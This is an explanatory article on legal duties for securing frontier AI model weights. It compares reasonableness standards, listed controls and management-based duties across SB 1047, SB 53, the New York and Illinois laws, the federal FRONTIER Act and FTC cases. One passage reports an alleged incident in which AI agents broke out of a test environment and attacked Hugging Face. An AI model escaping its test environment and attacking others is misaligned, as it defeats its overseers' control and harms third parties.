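# Reasonable Security or Listed Controls: How Laws Can Require AI Developers to Protect Model Weights

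## What are model weights, and how can a law require their protection?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts these numbers over huge amounts of text and other data until the model performs well, and the finished weights encode most of its capabilities. They are stored as ordinary files, so anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model.

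Lawmakers have therefore considered requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to protect their weights. A law could require "reasonable" security and leave regulators and courts to decide what that means, as SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have done. It could instead list the controls that every developer must install.

### Theft of weights

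Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

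A developer cannot retrieve a stolen copy of its model or delete it from someone else's machine, and it may not even notice the theft, because copying leaves the original in place. It can monitor users and close their accounts only on its own servers, and the thief runs the model elsewhere. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A stolen model does lose value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief's lead over people who train their own models may therefore shrink quickly, but the thief can still use the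 model to do any harm it is capable of.

Distillation and the loss of know-how are related to weight theft but need different remedies. In distillation, a rival sends a model many questions and trains a second model on the answers. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't involve copying the weights file, so a duty to prevent such copying would not cover it unless the drafters defined theft broadly. Know-how is harder to protect by law than weights are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas research insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations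 and people's memories. A law protecting weights therefore applies to a definite object that a developer can locate.

The people who might take weights differ greatly in skill. A criminal group might want to sell them or demand a ransom. An employee may already have access. A state intelligence service can combine hacking with bribery, planted job candidates and physical entry. RAND sorted attackers into five grades and listed 38 methods of attack. It judged eight of these methods probably out of reach for the three lower grades but feasible for one or both of the top two, which include the best-resourced state operations. Other methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed a good deal about the most advanced attacks but broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

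A recent criminal case illustrates the insider problem, although it involved documents rather than weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and data-centre software to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (January 2026). The judge later acquitted him of the espionage counts but upheld the trade-secret convictions, as Law360 reported in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

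Weights would be harder to take out this way because they are so large. A frontier model can fill terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, while sending two thousand pages takes seconds. A developer that watches or limits outgoing traffic has a real chance of stopping a transfer of weights before it finishes, which it would not have with a document.

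Developers already have a commercial reason to protect model weights, which are expensive to produce. The case for a legal duty is that a thief could use a dangerous model to harm other people, and a company that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend too little on preventing this. People disagree about how large that harm would be, and RAND left open which models, if any, need protection. A legal duty would also be pointless for a model whose developer has already published the weights.

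### Three forms of duty

Take one risk, that an employee copies weights to an outside server. A legislature could address it with a *reasonableness standard*, a duty whose content someone settles only when applying it:

> A developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent employees from copying model weights to servers outside its control.

It could instead require *enumerated controls*, meaning specific measures named in the law:

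> A developer shall (a) keep model weights only on servers entered in a register; (b) require two authorised employees to approve any transfer of weights from those servers; (c) limit each server's daily outgoing traffic to one per cent of the size of the weights; and (d) keep a log of all access for one year.

Or it could impose a *management-based duty*, under which the company must assess the risk and choose the measures itself:

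> A developer shall assess each year how an employee could copy model weights to an outside server, write a plan to reduce that risk, follow the plan, and have an independent auditor check that it has done so.

These clauses are illustrations, not quotations from any statute. They give a developer's security team different work. Under the reasonableness clause, the team must guess what a regulator or judge would later think adequate. It would probably look at what competitors do, read published security guidance, compare the cost of each measure with the risk, and record its reasons. The enumerated clause requires much less judgement, because the team only has to set up the register, the approval system, the traffic limit and the log. Under the management-based clause, the team first traces every route the weights could leave by, then chooses the measures it will be bound to follow.

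Suppose an engineer copies the weights to a test machine to investigate a bug, and a month later uploads them from there to a server he rents abroad. Under the reasonableness clause, the dispute is about whether a careful developer would have allowed weights to remain on a test machine, and experts could testify on both sides. Under the enumerated clause, the developer was in breach as soon as the file reached an unregistered machine, regardless of the later upload. Under the management-based clause, the developer broke its duty if its plan banned such copies and nobody enforced the ban. If the yearly assessment had overlooked test machines altogether, the case is harder to decide, because the clause does not specify how good an assessment must be.

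The results would be different if the engineer pulled a disk out of a registered server and carried it home. The developer might have satisfied all four listed items and still lost the model. A court applying the reasonableness clause could ask why nobody had locked the server room, if it read the clause as covering a theft that began with a disk and ended on an outside server.

### What Kaplow's analysis predicts

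The best-known economic account of this choice is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, which distinguishes rules from standards by when a law gets its content. A *rule* gets its content before people act, and a *standard* gets it afterwards, when a court or agency judges what they did. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard. In this sense, the enumerated clause above is a rule and the reasonableness clause is a standard.

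Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers must find out in advance what conduct to require. Standards cost more to apply, because each company must predict what the law will demand of it and each court must work out the answer. So rules pay off when the same situation recurs often, since lawmakers do the work once and everyone afterwards uses the result. In a bare version of the comparison, let *F* be the extra cost of writing the rule, *s* the saving each time somebody has to determine what the law requires, and *n* the number of such occasions. The rule is cheaper when

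*n* × *s* > *F*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a good list of weight-security controls costs $3 million more to write than a one-line standard, but saves $100,000 in legal and technical advice each time a developer reviews its weight security. The list recovers its extra cost after 30 reviews. If the law covers five developers and each does two reviews a year, that takes three years. If new hardware or new attacks make the list obsolete after two years, it never recovers that cost. If the same list applied to a hundred thousand shops, it would do so almost at once.

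The cost comparison therefore favours a standard for an industry with few developers and rare thefts, because few companies need to know what the law requires and courts will seldom have to decide. But the comparison leaves out the law's effect on behaviour, which Kaplow treats separately. People can find out what a rule requires more easily than what a standard will turn out to require, so they are more likely to comply with a rule. Where the harm is large and irreversible, even a small improvement in developers' precautions could be worth far more than $3 million in drafting costs.

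A standard often becomes clearer with use, because companies learn from each decision what counts as reasonable. Thefts of weights are rare, so if there is only one case in ten years, developers will learn little and keep guessing. But the few companies involved have the money and expertise to guess carefully, and legislators may well know less about securing weights than these companies do. On balance, Kaplow's analysis gives a weak reason to avoid a detailed statute here, and a stronger reason to have someone settle the content of the duty before a theft occurs.

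Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A rule can be crude ("encrypt all weights") or run to hundreds of pages with exceptions for every kind of server. A court applying a standard can likewise consider one fact or fifty. The common complaint that rules require pointless measures and miss important ones is therefore often about crude rules. Lawmakers can address it by adding detail, though this has drawbacks.

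### Leaving the measures to the company

Under a management-based duty, what the company must do is settled in advance, but the company decides much of it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) distinguishes this approach from two more familiar kinds of regulation by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. Technology-based regulation prescribes what firms do, as a list of controls would. Performance-based regulation prescribes results, such as a maximum level of emissions. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage, requiring firms to identify hazards and decide how to control them.

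Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule depends on what the government can easily find out. If it can measure results, it can regulate performance. If firms are similar and their technology is stable, it can prescribe technology, because one solution will suit nearly all of them. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, because firms know their own operations better than a regulator does.

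Weight security seems to fall into that last group. A year without a known theft might mean good security, good luck or an unnoticed theft, so results are a poor measure of security. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers was not feasible, so a law could not sensibly demand that no theft ever occur. Developers may be similar at any one moment, but their systems change fast, and Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a form of variety. The fit is imperfect because some basic controls probably suit every developer, and a law could list those.

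The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 food safety rules, for example, require meat and poultry plants to chart each stage of processing, identify the points where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. The plant chooses the limits and procedures. A similar rule for model weights might require a developer to chart each stage of a weights file's handling, from training to backup to serving customers, and set a limit on copying at each stage.

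The weakness is that a firm can write a good plan and do little to carry it out. The government has to choose whether to require planning, implementation or both. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less and to have a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but it does not require them to carry the plans out. American rules on chemical accidents go further by requiring yearly certification of operating procedures and compliance audits every three years. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that "good management" is itself ambiguous. A regulator who must decide whether a plan is good enough faces much the same difficulty as a judge deciding whether security was reasonable.

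### Enforcement before and after harm

A government can enforce any of the three clauses above by inspecting developers beforehand or by suing them after something has gone wrong, whether the clause lists controls or requires reasonable security. Kaplow's "before" and "after" refer to when the law gets its content, not to when it is enforced.

An inspector authorized to apply the reasonableness clause could find weights on an unguarded test machine and order the developer to remove them, even if nobody had stolen anything. A legislature could also enact the enumerated clause without inspections and let the state seek penalties only after a theft, by proving that a listed control was missing. The food rules combine both approaches. Plants need no advance approval for their plans, but as Coglianese and Lazer describe, the department can review plans and records, take its own samples, and find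 a violation either because a plan is deficient or because the plant has shipped contaminated food.

Whatever form the duty takes, the case for enforcing it before harm occurs is stronger for weights than the case for penalizing developers afterward. Penalties after a theft would be rare, and there would be none if the theft went undetected. They would not bring the model back, and the damage might exceed anything the company could pay. The small number of developers weakens the case for writing a detailed rule, but it makes early enforcement easier because a single agency could inspect all of them regularly. Its inspectors would need more expertise to judge a plan or a claim of reasonableness than to check four items on a list.

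## What did SB 1047 require, and what do later American laws require?

SB 1047 combined two of these kinds of duty. It required developers to make their security reasonable, and it also required them to write a safety plan, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require a written plan but not reasonable security. The difference matters most when a developer's plan honestly describes weak security, because that developer could violate SB 1047's standard but still comply with the later laws.

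### The security duty in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which it defined by computing power and cost. Until 2027, a model qualified if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power worth over $100 million. Training a covered model further created a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could change the computing thresholds. The dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

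SB 1047's security duty was a single sentence requiring a developer to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before starting to train a covered model. The terms "administrative", "technical" and "physical" are familiar from American data-security law, and they keep a developer from treating security as only a software problem. Administrative protections include background checks and rules about who may approve a transfer. Technical protections include encryption and traffic limits, and physical protections include locked server rooms. An engineer walking out with a disk would therefore also have raised a question about whether the developer's protections were reasonable.

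The protections had to prevent "unauthorized access to, misuse of, or unsafe post-training modifications of" the model, which covers more than theft. An employee who runs the weights without permission has gained unauthorised access even if the file never moves, and someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards has made an unsafe modification. The duty also applied to derivatives, including unmodified copies such as weights left on a test machine, but not to copies the developer no longer controlled.

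SB 1047 required security measures "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would have needed more protection than an equally expensive model that could not. But the duty applied before training began, when nobody could yet test what the model was able to do. A developer would have had to forecast the danger and then correct its security as results came in, and the bill did require a yearly re-evaluation.

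The sentence ended by including risks from "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that uses several routes, such as hacking, physical entry and deception, to establish itself inside an organisation's systems. State intelligence services are the obvious example. Under this wording, a developer could not have argued that it needed to plan only for ordinary criminals. But the wording can't have meant that developers had to stop every such attack, since by RAND's assessment none could yet do that. Developers would have had to take these attackers into account, but the sentence alone did not specify how much protection against them was enough.

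### What would have given "reasonable" its content

SB 1047's most direct way of spelling out developers' duties was official guidance. The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue guidance by January 2027, and every year after that, with "more specific components" of those duties. The guidance had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes many technical standards. It also needed approval from a nine-member board, which had one seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The agency could have used the guidance to list controls for weights. Developers only had to "consider" it, along with industry best practices, so a company with a good reason could have done something else. But a company that ignored the guidance without explanation would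 probably have had trouble persuading a judge that its security was reasonable.

The developer would have supplied more detail in its own plan, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would implement the required safeguards, and its requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. A rule that two named employees approve every export of weights would have met that standard, unlike a promise to "restrict access appropriately." The bill made senior staff responsible for compliance. It also required the developer to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the attorney general the full version on request.

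Auditors may have mattered more than courts under SB 1047. From 2026, the bill would have required a developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance with all the duties in the section, including the security sentence, not just with the developer's own protocol. Someone outside the company would therefore have had to judge every year whether its security was reasonable, without waiting for a theft. This answers part of the objection, drawn from Kaplow's analysis, that a standard stays vague where cases are rare. But developers could have redacted the published audit reports to remove trade secrets and details that might endanger public safety, so competitors would have learned little about which measures an auditor had accepted.

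If the attorney general sued, four considerations were relevant to whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks

None of the four considerations was conclusive. Comparing a developer with others is weak protection in an industry this small, because if all of them guard their weights poorly, each looks normal. The considerations applied to "reasonable care", a phrase used in other duties in the section, but the security sentence required reasonable *protections*. A court would probably have used the same considerations for both, but a defendant could have argued that it shouldn't.

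SB 1047 tied its maximum penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained on $200 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. Stolen weights are arguably stolen property, so the state might have been able to seek a penalty before the thief used them. Without harm or an imminent threat, the state could still have asked a court to order the developer to fix its security.

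### Vagueness and the veto

An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, which critics read as close to a guarantee. In response, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed the phrase to "reasonable care" in August 2024 and defended it as a standard that courts had applied for centuries.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, objected to the bill's approach as well as its wording. In a letter quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, it recommended "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", arguing that companies were still working out best practices. On this view, the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of choosing the measures they take. That is an argument against a list of controls at least as much as against a reasonableness standard. For weights,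 the problem with this approach is that a lawsuit cannot bring back a stolen model. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that after the August amendments the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he still found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous".

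Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and computing power, which could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not criticise the word "reasonable" in the message or call the security duty vague. The veto is therefore poor evidence that a reasonableness standard for weights was unworkable, though it meant that no agency, auditor or court ever tried to apply one.

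### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It requires "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write and publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must address, among other topics, the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

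This wording is narrower than SB 1047's in some places and silent in others. It usefully names insiders, but it covers modification and transfer, not access, so a framework could leave out an employee who runs the weights where they are already stored. It specifies neither a class of attacker nor a level of protection, whereas the EU AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for the most capable models. A Californian developer could satisfy the weights item by accurately describing security that would stop only a petty criminal.

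According to the digest of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must also describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a respected standard for weight security appeared, developers would face pressure to adopt it or explain publicly why they had not. The bill's findings state that safety will also depend on developers taking due care, but findings create no duty, and the operative sections contain nothing like SB 1047's security requirement.

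### What a state can enforce

The state can penalise a large developer for failing to publish the required documents, making false statements about risk, or not complying with its own framework (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *AI at the Frontier*, 2025). Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

In the earlier example, an engineer copies weights to a test machine and later uploads them to a rented server. If the developer promised in its framework that weights would stay on registered machines, it broke that promise when the copy reached the test machine, and the attorney general could sue without proving that the promise was sensible. If the developer promised only "industry-standard access controls", the case becomes an argument about what the industry does. A reasonableness standard would have produced much the same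 argument, but here the developer chose the words. If the framework openly states that researchers may copy weights to test machines, there may be no violation.

Developers therefore have a reason to be vague, since they could break any precise commitment they make. SB 1047 countered this by requiring objective, detailed protocols and by imposing a reasonableness duty that applied whatever the protocol contained. Under SB 53, the main check on vagueness is public criticism, which works poorly for security because companies have legitimate reasons to keep the details from attackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly criticizes relying on a developer's own policy. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants federal agencies to be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting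 standards.

Late amendments weakened SB 53 further. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed the definition of some reportable incidents to require actual harm. The narrower definition applies to theft of weights, which a developer must report as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report within 72 hours any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm.

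California has also used older laws against a frontier developer. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. The case is not about model weights. It concerns AI agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies, and a state could make the same allegations against a developer that promised strong weight security but did not provide it.

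The lawsuit also shows how hard it is to get evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 1047 would have entitled him to the unredacted protocol and audit report on request.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 stayed closer to SB 1047's wording. Like SB 1047, it relied on a safety and security protocol, which had to describe reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections, including against sophisticated actors. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised this version because it would give people recourse against companies that failed to protect them.

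Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble SB 53, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The item on model weights now matches California's almost word for word, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sets out, and no longer contains the word "reasonable". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and drops the outside audits in earlier drafts, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

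Unlike California, New York has a dedicated regulator. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law and enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. An office that reads every developer's framework can compare them and ask why one is less detailed than the others, even if it cannot require reasonable security.

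Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Developers' frameworks under the Act must also cover how they protect unreleased weights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois is the first of the three states to require an annual independent audit, as *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains. The audit makes a developer's promises easier to enforce, because someone with access to its systems will check, for example, whether two employees approve each export. Illinois does not require weight protections to be reasonable, so its auditors, unlike those under SB 1047, can find full compliance with a poor framework.

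### The position in December 2026

SB 53 is the only one of these laws in force, and Congress has not overridden any of them. This table compares the vetoed SB 1047 with the state laws and the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Duty concerning weights | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Reasonable protections, appropriate to the risk | Attorney general; up to 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
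| SB 53 (California) | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | As SB 53 | Financial Services office and attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | As SB 53, with an annual audit | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
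| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Publish and follow practices for securing nonpublic weights; federal minimum requirements for frameworks | US attorney general and participating states; up to $1 million per violation per day | Pending in the House |

The Illinois dates and penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Other states may adopt stricter auditing requirements. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that a Massachusetts Senate proposal would have outside evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months.

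### Federal bills and weight security

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. It would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Seven weeks later the same sponsors introduced a shorter bill, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

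The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the state approach and adds to it. A large developer would have to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than the states' "unreleased", which someone might read as excluding a model that customers can use but not download. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would be a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt.

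The most important addition here is rulemaking. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, covering every listed topic including weights, and then review them at least once a year. This could give the duty concrete requirements before a theft occurs, and an agency can revise a regulation faster than Congress can amend a statute. But the bill doesn't settle how far the power goes. "Minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" could mean that every framework must commit to certain controls, such as two-person approval for exports, or only that every framework must discuss exports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the power as narrow. It also treats conformity with the minimum requirements as part of a developer's duty under section 4, but section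 4 never mentions them, and the penalties in that section apply to violations of "this section". A developer fined for falling below the minimum would surely raise this in its defense.

For the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a federally licensed verification organisation would also report at least every six months on whether the company's framework and safeguards were adequate. This is the closest the bill comes to SB 1047's reasonableness standard, but it treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model might pass that test with mediocre security, even if one more cheap control would have halved the risk of theft. Under a reasonableness standard, the company's failure to add that control would be relevant.

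Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) summarises its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and would have to register with the Commerce Department, but would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This danger would be acute if lawmakers also had such evaluators judge weight security, because no simple test shows whether a security plan is good enough, so the evaluator's own standard would largely decide what the developer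 had to do.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has told lawmakers that the draft's wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

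The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. A requirement of reasonable security for model weights falls outside all three areas, so on a plain reading a state could still enact the one in SB 1047, though not the audit that went with it. Developers could argue that Congress meant to keep states out of their security altogether, because another provision lets states regulate the use of AI only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers concerning "model development, training, evaluation, or release". In either case, states would keep their generally applicable laws, including the unfair competition laws that California is now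 using against OpenAI.

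## How has the Federal Trade Commission turned "reasonable" into specific practices?

No agency or court ever applied SB 1047's security requirement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, has enforced a similar duty on ordinary companies for two decades. It does so under a 1914 statute that mentions neither computers nor security. Its cases concern personal data such as card numbers and medical records, and it is uncertain whether the statute would cover a theft of model weights. Even so, these cases are the longest American record of a regulator working out what "reasonable" security requires in practice.

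### Section 5 and the unfairness test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". A company can violate the ban on deception by promising encryption and not using it. California's SB 53 is similar in that it holds a developer to its own published framework. The ban on unfair practices is closer to a duty of reasonable security because it applies even if the company promised nothing.

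Congress considered listing unfair practices in 1914 and decided against it. A Senate committee, which the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) quotes, reasoned that even if Congress outlawed twenty practices it would be "quite possible to invent others". In 1994 Congress did set limits, writing into 15 U.S.C. 45(n) a test that the FTC had announced in 1980. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if:

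- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury

A hotel that keeps card numbers in an unprotected file exposes its guests to fraud, a substantial injury they can't avoid because they can't inspect the hotel's network. The last part of the test concerns the cost of better security. The Third Circuit read the whole provision as a cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security against what stronger security would cost consumers. A company can therefore suffer a breach without having acted unfairly. The FTC can also act before a breach, because the injury need only be likely.

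### How a list of failures built up

The FTC typically investigates a company, then drafts a complaint setting out what the company failed to do. The company usually signs a consent order, a settlement that binds it for 20 years without requiring it to admit liability. Section 5 carries no civil penalty for a first violation, so the FTC needs the order before it can threaten the company with one. In 2018, each violation of an order, or each day of a continuing violation, could cost a company up to $41,484, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

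By August 2015 the FTC had brought more than 50 actions over weak security, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015) by the law firm Wiley. All had settled except those against Wyndham and LabMD, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2015). The complaints make similar allegations. This table compares the allegations in those two cases with those in an earlier complaint against CardSystems, which processed card payments.

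| Failure alleged | CardSystems (2006) | Wyndham (2012) | LabMD (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data | Kept personal data in a vulnerable format for up to 30 days | Let hotels store card data in readable text | Let staff email personal data to their own accounts |
| Weak logins | Did not use strong passwords | Left factory passwords in place | Did not require password changes or two-factor authentication |
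| Open access | Did not limit connections among its computers and to the internet | Had no firewalls at critical points | Let staff see data they did not need for their jobs |
| Unchecked risks | Did not assess foreseeable attacks | Did not watch for malware from an earlier breach | Ran no penetration tests |
| Poor detection | Did too little to detect or investigate intrusions | Did too little to detect or investigate intrusions | Did not notice a file-sharing program |

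These complaints give companies a fairly clear list of bad practices, such as leaving default passwords unchanged and files unencrypted, but a company that avoids all of them can still only guess whether it has complied. The FTC usually alleges that a set of failures, "taken together", was unreasonable, without specifying whether any one of them would have broken the law alone. It also has no occasion to publish a complaint against a company whose security was good, so the complaints don't show how much security is enough.

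The FTC's guidance offers some advice on what companies should do. Its 2007 booklet *Protecting Personal Information* recommended that businesses consider encrypting stored data, install vendors' patches, use firewalls and strong passwords, and plan how to respond to a breach. *Start with Security*, a 2015 guide cited in Akin Gump's *3rd Circuit Affirms FTC's Cybersecurity Oversight*, drew lessons from the agency's own cases. The 2007 booklet did not state that Section 5 required any particular practice, so companies could choose other measures but could also argue later that nobody had told them the rules.

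### Wyndham and fair notice

Wyndham, a hotel group, made that argument. It licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels, whose guest and payment systems connected to Wyndham's network in Phoenix, Arizona. In April 2008, hackers entered the network of one Phoenix hotel, then guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator's account on Wyndham's network. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia.

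Hackers returned in March 2009 through another administrative account and took card data on about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. The FTC alleged that Wyndham noticed nothing for two months, until customers complained about fraudulent charges. Wyndham then found that computers at more than thirty hotels had malware from the earlier attack. Later that year, a third intrusion exposed about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels, and Wyndham learned of it only when a card company passed on complaints. The FTC put the total fraud loss at $10.6 million or more.

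The FTC alleged basic security failures. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that made the software. Another hotel connected to Wyndham's network with an operating system that hadn't received a security update in more than three years. Wyndham also lacked an adequate inventory of the computers on its network, so it couldn't trace the source of at least one attack.

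Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the FTC had never given fair notice of the specific practices it required. Due process requires that a party be able to know what the law demands before the government punishes that party for breaking it. Wyndham wanted the strict version of this fair notice requirement, under which a company must be able to tell with "ascertainable certainty" how an agency reads the law.

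The Third Circuit held that this strict test applies only when judges defer to an agency's interpretation. In those cases, the agency may choose any permissible reading of an ambiguous law, and its choice can change with the administration, so companies need clearer warning. But Wyndham had itself repeatedly argued that no FTC interpretation deserved deference here. The judges would therefore interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. A civil law regulating business fails to give that notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". In 2024, the Supreme Court largely ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of statutes, so the looser test probably now covers most disputes of this kind.

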